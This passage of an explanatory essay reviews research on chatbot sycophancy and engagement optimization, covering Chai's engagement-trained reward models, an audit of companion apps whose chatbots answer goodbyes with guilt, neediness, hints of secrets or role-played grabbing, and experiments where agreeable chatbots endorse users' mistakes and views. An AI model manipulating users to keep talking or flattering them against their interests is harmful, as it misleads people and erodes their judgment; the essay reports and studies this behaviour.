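Some of them had lost something they saw as a companion. "He was part of my routine, my peace, my emotional balance", one wrote in a post quoted in Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (2026). Others had built creative work around the model, or objected mainly to having no say. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts on X from the first protest in August 2025 and found that posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" contained twice as many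 claims about rights, consent and autonomy. So people who wanted GPT-4o back didn't necessarily want flattery. Many may have valued its warmth, which is reasonable to want from a chatbot, although Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments suggest that warmth can come with more mistakes.

OpenAI responded to these preferences even as it removed the model. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm and a style called "Friendly". These settings let a user choose a warmer chatbot without making it warmer for everyone. She is also less likely to be surprised by the tone, because she asked for it. But a user who picks "Friendly" may not realise that the chatbot could also agree with her more.

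The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). OpenAI planned to switch off the May 2024 version, the oldest still available to developers, on 23 October. A supporter who posts as BlueBeba had proposed that the company publish the model's weights, without its training data or methods, so that people could run it themselves. He complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o obsolete enough to retire but too valuable to release.

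## Engagement: how companion apps gain from keeping users talking

Some of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o had used a general assistant as a companion. Companion apps sell companionship directly, through a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Their makers can also learn from ratings, but they have far more data on what users do, and users can do the same thing for very different reasons.

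Suppose the candle seller talks to a companion app on four evenings.

| What happens | Her judgment (approval) | What the app records (engagement) |
|---|---|---|
| She asks how to word an apology to her brother, likes the answer and leaves after a minute | Good | One message |
| The chatbot mocks her shop and she argues with it for half an hour | Bad | Many messages |
| She says goodbye, the chatbot says it will be lonely, and she stays out of guilt | Mixed | A longer conversation |
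| She says goodbye, the chatbot hints at a secret, and she stays to hear it | Depends on the secret | A longer conversation |

A developer who rewards long conversations will train the chatbot away from the good advice of the first evening and towards the behaviour of the other three evenings, while one who rewards ratings will keep the advice and drop the mockery. Flattery may do well on both measures, but training for engagement can also encourage teasing, quarrelling and clinging, which are not sycophantic.

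Counting return visits is a fairer way to judge the first evening, which had the shortest conversation of the four. If the apology works, she may open the app again the next day. But she may also come back because she feels sorry for the chatbot, and that visit would count the same.

### How Chai chose replies that kept people talking

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, was early and unusually open about optimizing for engagement. Its researchers wrote in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. On its blog, the company called retention, the share of new users who send at least one message thirty days after joining, its "north star metric". Retention takes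 a month to measure, and testing a bad model for that long may annoy users, so the company used mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session, as a quicker substitute.

Paid raters would have been slow and expensive, and might have struggled to judge what engages somebody else. Irvine and colleagues instead took their training labels from what users had already done, and compared three kinds:

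- Continuation. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. With *K* = 2, the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation count as engaging and the last two don't.
- Retries. Users could ask the app to replace a reply, and a reply that somebody had replaced counted as bad.
- Star ratings. The app asked users to rate 5 per cent of replies from one to four stars.

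Continuing a conversation is an engagement signal, and a star rating is an approval signal. Pressing retry is partly both, because it is behaviour that also expresses a judgment of the reply.

The researchers used these labels to train a reward model that estimated how likely a user was to find a reply engaging. The chatbot was a six-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. The app then used best-of-*N* sampling, which left the chatbot's weights unchanged but showed users only the reply with the highest predicted engagement out of every four candidates.

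Irvine and colleagues then gave different groups of new users different reward models for thirty days and compared them with a group that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't replace the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

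These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30 per cent gain raises that number to 13.

In the first two rows, selecting for continuation lengthened conversations much more than selecting against retries did, but selecting against retries improved retention about twice as much. Conversation length was therefore a poor proxy for retention, the company's real target. Selecting for star ratings also lengthened conversations less than selecting for continuation did. Choosing replies likely to earn at least two or three stars added 9 or 10 per cent, but choosing those likely to earn four added only about 1 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues took this to mean that avoiding poor replies matters more than aiming for top-rated ones, which already made up 84 per cent of rated replies.

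The size of the gains is less certain than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports increases of up to 70 per cent in conversation length, but the largest gain in the detailed results is about 54 per cent, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The manuscript also has placeholders where some figures should be. Still, the experiments were large and randomised, and they measured real behaviour.

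Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether users were glad they had stayed. They assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and return more often. That is plausible, but their labels depend on the reverse inference, that people who talk longer are captivated. A half-hour quarrel with a chatbot would have counted as a string of engaging replies.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

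A user who keeps talking after saying goodbye may not have wanted to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. They found farewells in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in two other collections. In the longest conversations, the share was more than half. The most involved users are thus the most likely to say they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to respond.

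The researchers then tested six of the most downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. Together, these five apps gave 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

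De Freitas and colleagues sorted these replies into six tactics and tested five of them on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received either a neutral goodbye or one of the tactics. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with the same kinds of reply and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

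| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
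| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The headline increase of up to 14 times is in the number of messages, which rose from 0.23 to 3.60 when the chatbot hinted that it had something more to say. Time spent rose about sixfold, to a little over a minute and a half. The relative effect is large, but the delay is short, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would persist over many such goodbyes.

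Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the tactics' effect on engagement. After the chat, people rated how angry, guilty and curious they had felt at the chatbot's reply, and how enjoyable they had expected it to be to continue. De Freitas and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect ran through each of these. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after every tactic, but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick rebuke before leaving.

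A further experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hint alone. The hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Overall, the research found evidence of curiosity and anger, but not of guilt. The researchers suggest that guilt may need a closer relationship than anyone can form with a companion in fifteen minutes. People who have talked to the same companion for a year may respond differently.

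Many participants also stayed out of politeness, even though they knew they were talking to a machine. Of 250 conversations that continued after a tactic, 75 per cent included a second statement that the person was leaving, and 43 per cent included a polite reply. One person reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

The "manipulative" category is broad. It includes replies like "Leaving already?", which a host usually means as a compliment, and people who read that reply were no more inclined to quit the app than those who read a neutral one. But even excluding all replies of this kind, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies used some other tactic.

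The audit also can't show that anyone designed the farewells, though De Freitas and colleagues describe them as something companies exploit. Users write many of the characters on these apps, and a chatbot trained on novels may cling because lovers in novels do. Chai, which had published its method for lengthening conversations, had the lowest rate of these farewells among the five commercial apps. This counts against a simple link between optimizing for engagement and begging users to stay. A proper test would compare one chatbot's farewells before and after training for engagement, which outsiders can't do.

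Selection could favour one of these tactics even if nobody designed it. The role-played grab and the plea of neediness annoyed people enough to threaten the app's future income. The hint kept people longest and didn't increase their intention to quit, although they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that tracked both session length and cancellations would tend to drop the first two tactics and keep the hint. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), the abstract of a later talk on the same research, adds that curiosity was less likely to keep people talking if they perceived manipulative intent.

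### How the apps earn money

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. De Freitas and colleagues report that, at the time of the audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish sold premium extras.

These sources of income reward different things. Let *a* be the advertising income from an hour of conversation, *c* the cost of computing it, and *s* the price of a monthly subscription. If a user talks for *h* more hours a month, and this raises the chance that she renews by *r*, the company's gain is

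(*a* − *c*)*h* + *sr*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour of conversation brings in 3p of advertising and costs 6p to compute, and that a subscription costs £10. If the candle seller talks for twenty more hours, the company loses 60p on the conversations. If those hours also make her 10 percentage points more likely to renew, it gains £1 on average, leaving it 40p ahead. The extra hours are profitable only because they attach her to the app. If advertising paid more than computing cost, every extra minute would be profitable, including the minutes she spent arguing. Chai's researchers found that sampling sixteen candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14 per cent, but they stayed with four, partly because more samples cost more to compute.

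Character.AI shows that heavy use doesn't guarantee a profit. The company was worth $1 billion in 2023. By late 2026 it had about 12 million monthly users who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), though the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) put the number of users above 20 million. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, saying it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. That is roughly 40 to 75 cents per user each month. The chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

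Families brought most of the legal challenges. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to her lawsuit, he believed he had fallen in love with one of the app's characters, and the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several similar ones, so the claims did not go to trial. Character.AI says it takes safety seriously, and it introduced new limits for minors.

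Character.AI's bankruptcy also put users' conversations up for sale. Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026) reports that the contract for the sale of the app covers chat content, account data, usage analytics and training data. The winning bidder was a new company, Smirks and Pangs, with $24.7 million in cash. Users who confided in a character in 2024 couldn't have known who would later profit from keeping them talking. A coalition of American states objected that some chats mention self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and that nothing obliges the buyer to honour the old privacy policy once the sale closes. Character.AI replied that the buyer was acquiring a platform to run, not just data, and would receive nothing from users under 18. A Delaware court was due to rule on the sale in early December.

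Replika users can become strongly attached to the chatbot. About half have a romantic relationship with it, according to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025). When the company removed erotic role-play, users reported something like grief, according to earlier research by De Freitas and colleagues. This attachment gives a company a reason to look after its users, because they care about the product and will protest if it gets worse. It also makes leaving hard, so the company can keep users who are no longer happy with the product.

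In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they "monetize user engagement", generate replies, and develop and approve characters. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Only one of the five apps in which De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells, Character.AI, belonged to a company on the list.

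The FTC issued these orders under a power to study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so they don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The agency doesn't appear to have published any findings since. In January 2026, a lawyer at the firm that represented Garcia requested the agency's internal records on the harm chatbots do to children, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. A separate FTC investigation of AI companies, which the agency confirmed that autumn, concerns risks to consumers more broadly.

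### What three weeks of agreement did to human company

A chatbot can also become more attractive because the alternatives start to seem worse. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,075 people. It compared a sycophantic chatbot, instructed to affirm the user's views, with a neutral one, instructed to lay out several perspectives without taking sides. Both had the same instructions on tone.

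At the outset, people said they wanted understanding and recognition more from friends and family than from AI. The sycophantic chatbot provided both better than the neutral one did, but people found its practical advice no more useful. After one conversation with it, they expected a friend, partner or relative to need slightly more effort to understand them, and they felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through.

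In the longest experiment, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or belonged to a control group without a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues mainly compared people who used a sycophantic chatbot with people who used a neutral one. The sycophantic group ended up almost as willing to seek advice from the chatbot as from people close to them. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before and felt just as well understood by them. But the neutral group felt better understood by humans than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the drop in satisfaction.

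A drop of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. Unlike a companion app, the chatbot played no character and forgot each conversation when it ended. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether an app that remembers its user would have a larger effect or whether people would tire of it.

In a final experiment, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. A company that offered all three would therefore see people move towards the sycophantic one by choice, and could truthfully say it was giving them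 what they wanted.

### The case for keeping people company

Companies and users can reply that company is what these apps sell, and that nobody complains when a novelist keeps readers up late. In a 2024 American Psychiatric Association poll, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app it may be doing more harm than good* (2025), nearly a third of American adults said they felt lonely at least once a week. De Freitas, one of the sharpest critics of the farewells, has also found that AI companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. Part of his evidence comes from a study in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. A long conversation may be just what the app should provide for someone who is otherwise alone in the evenings, and a developer who treated every long session as a sign of a problem would be insulting that person.

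This seems right but incomplete. The three-week experiment partly supports it, since people who felt understood by a chatbot didn't withdraw from others. But Ibrahim and colleagues detected no wider benefit from feeling understood, and relief after a week of conversations doesn't show that a person is less lonely after a year.

The defence justifies offering company to people who want it, but not pressing them to stay once they have said they are going. The extra minutes might have counted as a service if the hint of a secret had made the conversation more enjoyable, but it didn't. The Flourish result shows that an app can keep people company without pressing them to stay when they say goodbye, but not that an app dependent on advertising could afford to do so.

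### What the makers of general assistants say

The makers of general assistants reject the companion apps' goal of keeping users talking, at least in public. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it didn't judge ChatGPT by time spent, and cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. By that standard, a one-minute visit can be a success. OpenAI added that it did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. Return visits are also an engagement signal, though, and they don't distinguish users who came back for advice from those who came back for praise. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, includes a rule against encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's real interest. The rule covers Claude's conduct, so readers can't tell from it which usage figures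 Anthropic compares when it chooses between versions of the model.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that commercial pressure pushes general assistants, like companion apps, to keep users talking. Usage-based prices and retention targets reward continued interaction even when a user would be better off with less. Companies can immediately count huge numbers of thumbs-ups and further messages but rarely learn whether someone later regretted a decision, so training tends to follow the more plentiful signals. The argument doesn't show how much these incentives have influenced any particular company.

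Outsiders can check for obvious tactics by sending an assistant 200 goodbyes and reading the replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did with the companion apps, so a chatbot that pleaded with people to stay would soon be found out. Subtler habits are harder to judge. An assistant that ends every answer by offering to do more may be prolonging the conversation or helping, and often does both. Outsiders also can't see how much return visits count when a company decides what to release. The public learned about the role of return rates at OpenAI, and about a later target for daily users, from employees who spoke to The New York Times.

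## Why flattery that fits the user's views passes the check on motives

Adults routinely discount praise from somebody who wants their money, as the candle seller would discount the shopfitter's. A chatbot that gains from her approval may still get past her, and the reasons can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. People judge a speaker's goodwill from the incentives they know about and the intentions they perceive.
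2. A claim that fits what they already believe prompts little checking, and makes its source look better informed.
3. A speaker who gains when they are pleased seems to share their interest.
4. Nothing they can see in the conversation points the other way.

If these premises are all true, a user who checks a flattering chatbot in the ordinary way will conclude that it knows its subject and means well. Experiments give the most support to the premise about incentives and the least to the one about shared interest.

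### How people weigh a speaker's incentives

Oktar and colleagues, in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, model a listener who works backwards from a piece of advice to the reasons somebody might have had for giving it. They assume that the speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

speaker's reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × own reward.

The number λ measures a speaker's benevolence, from 0 if he cares only about himself to 1 if he cares only about the listener. He tends to recommend whatever scores highest on a mixture of her interests and his own, weighted by λ, but he sometimes makes mistakes. The listener has some idea of his λ and of what he stands to gain, and she considers how likely he would have been to recommend the same thing if it had been bad for her.

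In a simplified case without the errors, a credit card is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the listener, and the adviser gets a bonus worth *b* to him if she signs up. He will recommend a bad card whenever (1 − λ)*b* is greater than λ. The bonus has to be above 0.25 for a stranger with a λ of 0.2 to do this, and above 4 for a close friend with a λ of 0.8. If the bonus is 1, the stranger recommends every card, so after hearing his advice she still has only a 50 per cent chance of getting a good one. The friend recommends only good cards, so she can believe him.

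In the first experiment, 626 American adults rated recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. People rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than others. They were more convinced when the adviser was closer to them and the bonus was smaller, and the bonus mattered less when the adviser was close. The model's predictions for the sixteen combinations of adviser and bonus correlated with people's average answers at .94 to .99.

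This doesn't show that people reason the way the model describes. A much simpler rule, which subtracts the incentive from the benevolence, explained the same share of the variation in individual answers, about 32 per cent. The argument about chatbots hardly depends on which of the two people use, since either would make them warier of an adviser with a large bonus.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment told people what the adviser would earn. Something similar seems to happen outside experiments, because Oktar and colleagues cite research in which patients became more sceptical of medical advice after learning that drug companies pay doctors. But those patients first had to learn about the payments. A listener who doesn't know the incentive has only her impression of the speaker, and Sperber and colleagues point out that such impressions may be systematically mistaken. Psychologists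 have found that people explain behaviour too much by character and too little by circumstances, which they call the fundamental attribution error. If the candle seller makes this error about a chatbot, she will attribute its encouragement to a kind and helpful nature when it comes from training.

Michaelian's view that people rarely scrutinise a speaker at all would count against the premise, but it wouldn't help the candle seller, because she would be even less likely to notice flattery if she seldom checked motives.

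### Why agreement makes a source look informed

Some psychologists have argued that people believe whatever they hear and check it only afterwards. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which Daniel Gilbert's group taught people supposed Hopi words through sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal indicating whether it was true. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. But the falsehood of a sentence about a Monishna has no consequences for anyone. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used sentences whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", people no longer believed them automatically.

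A candle seller with £40,000 at stake has good reason to care whether a chatbot's welcome forecast is false, which counts against the idea that welcome claims escape checking. But caring may not help her much, because she checks the forecast against what she already believes, and it fits. She would have to look for outside evidence, such as the accounts of a similar shop, and agreeing with the forecast gives her no particular reason to start.

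Agreement also changes what the user thinks of the source. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro model newspaper readers who want only the truth but don't know how good each newspaper is. These readers reasonably conclude that a newspaper is better when its reports match what they expected.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose the candle seller is 80 per cent sure of an opinion. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be well informed, in which case it is right 90 per cent of the time, or guessing, in which case it is right half the time. A well-informed chatbot would agree with her with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a guessing one with probability 0.5. If it agrees, the chance that it is well informed rises from 50 per cent to 0.74 / 1.24, or about 60 per cent. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.26 /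 0.76, or about 34 per cent. This inference is reasonable rather than vain, because if she is usually right, a source that contradicts her is usually wrong.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, newspapers slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs to gain a reputation for quality. Newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model do this too, but only because readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers don't enjoy it, so flattery could work even on a user who doesn't want to be flattered. Their model also predicts less slant where readers later find out what happened. This suggests that a chatbot is less likely to flatter a user about a spreadsheet formula, which the user can soon test, than about a candle shop's prospects over the next five years.

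The content check also misses what a source leaves out. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* summarises an MIT simulation in which a chatbot that could state only verified facts still drew users into false beliefs by choosing facts that supported what they already suspected.

### Why users don't keep a tally

In principle, constant agreement is evidence of a dishonest chatbot, because an honest one would sometimes disagree. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how strong this evidence is. Suppose an honest assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and a "pleaser" agrees with everything the user thinks. Before asking anything, the candle seller thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her chatbot is a pleaser.

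If she is 80 per cent sure of an opinion, an honest assistant agrees with probability 0.74, as above, and a pleaser always agrees. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is talking to a pleaser after one agreement is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.74) ≈ 0.37.

After ten agreements on separate questions, 0.74 becomes 0.74¹⁰, or about 0.05, and the chance rises to about 90 per cent. The result depends heavily on how sure she was to begin with:

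| How sure she is of each opinion | Chance that an honest assistant agrees | Chance of a pleaser after one agreement | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 46% | over 99% |
| 80% | 74% | 37% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 33% | 66% |

A single agreement barely raises a user's suspicion that the chatbot is a pleaser, but it considerably raises her confidence in her own opinion. If she held the opinion with 80 per cent confidence and allows for a 30 per cent chance that the chatbot is a pleaser, her confidence rises to about 91 per cent. If the chatbot is a pleaser, her confidence should have stayed at 80 per cent.

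Ten agreements would be a real warning, but it is hard to imagine anyone counting them. The user would have to remember how sure she was before each answer, which is difficult once the answer has made her surer. The questions must also be separate, since ten encouraging replies about the same shop in one evening are little more evidence than one. Agreement with her firmest opinions is the weakest evidence, as the bottom row of the table shows, yet bad advice that fits those opinions would be the hardest to shake off. She also finds it plausible that the chatbot agreed each time because she was right.

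The count is even harder to interpret with real chatbots, because they don't agree with everything. Suppose a subtler pleaser agrees with nine opinions in ten. Ten agreements out of ten would then raise the candle seller's suspicion only to 75 per cent. Nine out of ten would leave it at 49 per cent, so one mild objection, perhaps about the colour of the shop sign, would restore much of the seller's trust.

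Some people do keep a rough count. Some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied compared ChatGPT's answers with search results and books, and one recommended always checking at least three independent sources. Others compared releases of the model. One user said the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and the versions after May became too agreeable. But the update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery also came out that April. The user may have meant the restored version, but a count kept from memory is evidently not very reliable.

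### When a speaker's gain looks like the listener's

The second experiment by Oktar and colleagues suggests that people don't distrust every speaker who gains from being believed, so they may not distrust a chatbot just because they learn that it was trained on their ratings. The experiment used the same advisers and kinds of recommendation, with 555 new participants, but now the adviser and the listener gained together. They split the referral bonus equally. Houses with high commissions were good ones that had to sell quickly at a steep discount, and doctors received payments based on how well their earlier patients had done.

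Larger incentives now made the advice more convincing. The crude rule, which always subtracts the incentive, predicted the opposite, and its predictions correlated negatively with people's answers in all three scenarios. The full model's predictions correlated with those answers at .96.

To allow for shared rewards, the researchers added a number ρ for how closely the two payoffs go together. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the chance that the advice is good for the listener, given that the speaker gains *x* (also between 0 and 1), is

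(1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρ*x*.

If the speaker gains the full amount (*x* = 1), the listener stays at 50 per cent when ρ is 0 and rises to 90 per cent when ρ is 0.8.

A chatbot trained on approval gains only when its user is pleased, so ρ depends on how closely pleasing the user is tied to informing them. When the candle seller asks for a spreadsheet formula, ρ is high, because she will be pleased only if the formula works. When she asks about the shop's prospects, pleasing her may have little to do with informing her, and the right ρ might be 0.2, which gives 60 per cent. If she still uses the 0.8 she learned from formulas, she will believe the forecast far too readily.

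This application to chatbots is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. The experiment taught people that the payoffs were shared, checked their understanding and gave them feedback, and the researchers still excluded 83 people who hadn't understood. It therefore shows what people do once they have grasped a shared payoff, but not whether they see one wherever a speaker wants them to be happy. Diners, for example, know that a waiter's tip depends on their good mood, but few conclude from this that he will be honest about the food.

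Many users may never think about what a chatbot gains. To them it resembles the adviser with no referral bonus, the most convincing kind in the first experiment. The argument holds even if these users don't believe the chatbot shares their interests, because they know of no incentive that counts against it. That belief matters mainly for people who know that ratings shape the answers and see no harm in it. The Reddit users who thought OpenAI was flattering them to sell subscriptions had concluded the opposite, that the company gained at their expense.

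### What a user can see

Somebody who watches a conversation for cues will notice gushing praise, but a chatbot can agree with every mistake without gushing. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Invisible Saboteurs* with 24 students new to machine learning. Each student had to repair two faulty training scripts, one for a model that predicted who earned a high income and one for a model that predicted wine quality. Each script contained four planted errors, such as a dataset with ten times as many examples of one kind as of the other.

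The students used a different chatbot for each script. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received the output of another model that inferred the student's misconceptions from the conversation. One chatbot went along with the misconceptions and the other corrected them. The researchers designed the two to be similar in sentiment and to behave alike whenever the student had made no mistake.

Students corrected fewer misconceptions with the agreeable chatbot and ended up with worse machine learning models. They relied on unhelpful advice in about 47 per cent of interactions with it, compared with 3 per cent for the other chatbot. Yet they rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71 per cent said they had noticed no difference between them. The sample is small, and novices are the least able to spot a wrong answer about machine learning, though they are also the most likely to ask. Even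 a careful user would find it hard to see the problem in one conversation, because the slant follows each user's own view.

### How people judge a chatbot that takes their side

The premises imply that people will trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them, and several experiments have tested this directly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three of them.

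The paper's best-known figure is that eleven models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. Across three collections of text, the study found similar gaps. On requests for advice, the models' approval rate was 48 points higher than people's. On posts where a Reddit forum had found the user at fault, the models approved in 51 per cent of cases and the forum in none, because the posts were selected that way. On statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models approved in 47 per cent of cases, but there were no human answers to compare. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

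Figures in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues support this. When replies to requests for advice clearly took a side, people approved of what the user had done 39 per cent of the time and the models 77 to 94 per cent. But most replies didn't clearly take a side, and the gap is much smaller when all replies are counted. About 19 per cent of GPT-4o's replies explicitly approved, compared with 12 per cent of people's. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

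Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined they had done something the Reddit forum had condemned, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They told both to be polite and empathic.

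People who had talked to the approving chatbot about a real quarrel felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality and were 13 per cent more likely to want to use it again. They also gave it 9 per cent more "moral trust", a score that includes how far they think the chatbot is truthful, is genuine and "has goodwill". This score is close to a direct measure of how the chatbot does on the benevolence check, and agreement raised it.

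Some of the difference in these comparisons may come from people's dislike of being condemned unfairly, because the disapproving chatbot sided against the user whatever she said. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Nobody knows who was in the right in the real quarrels, so some people may have been correct to feel better about themselves after talking to the approving chatbot.

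People also had trouble telling agreement from fairness. Some described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint, 7 per cent of people who encountered the approving version mentioned its objectivity in their written comments, as did 8 per cent of those who encountered the disapproving one, about the same share. In an experiment with imagined quarrels, people who thought their adviser more objective were swayed more by its approval.

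In three experiments, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people discuss political topics such as gun control with chatbots that validated or challenged their views. When asked about bias, people saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although both kinds had been instructed to take a side. People apparently noticed the slant only when it went against them. They also preferred the validating chatbots, and talking to them left people more inclined to think themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

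The effects on opinions were modest. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the challenging one made them 2.28 points less extreme. A GPT model with no special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

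The third experiment separated the effect of facts from that of validation by having only some chatbots offer facts. With facts, the agreeing chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging one. Without facts, it made no difference to extremity whether the chatbot agreed or challenged. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts changed opinions, while validation made the conversation enjoyable.

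### When flattery costs trust

Other experiments have found the opposite effect on trust. In *Flattering to Deceive*, María Victoria Carro (2024) had people answer factual questions with either the standard ChatGPT or a version built to be sycophantic, then let them choose whether to keep using it. Those given the sycophantic version said they trusted it less and were less likely to keep using it. The questions had right answers that people could verify, and a user who catches a chatbot agreeing with a plain error has reason to distrust it, however pleasant it is.

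A chatbot's manner also affects whether people trust its agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang (2025) varied both whether a chatbot adapted to people's opinions and how friendly it was. Agreeing with people made a friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered their trust, but it made a less friendly one seem more genuine and raised their trust. This fits Plutarch's remark about the sharp sauce, and it suggests that the GPT-4o update failed because it combined agreement with friendliness. Agreement from a curt chatbot is more convincing than agreement from an affectionate one, and it would be harder to catch. A developer that responded to complaints by removing the compliments could therefore end up with a chatbot whose agreement people trusted more.

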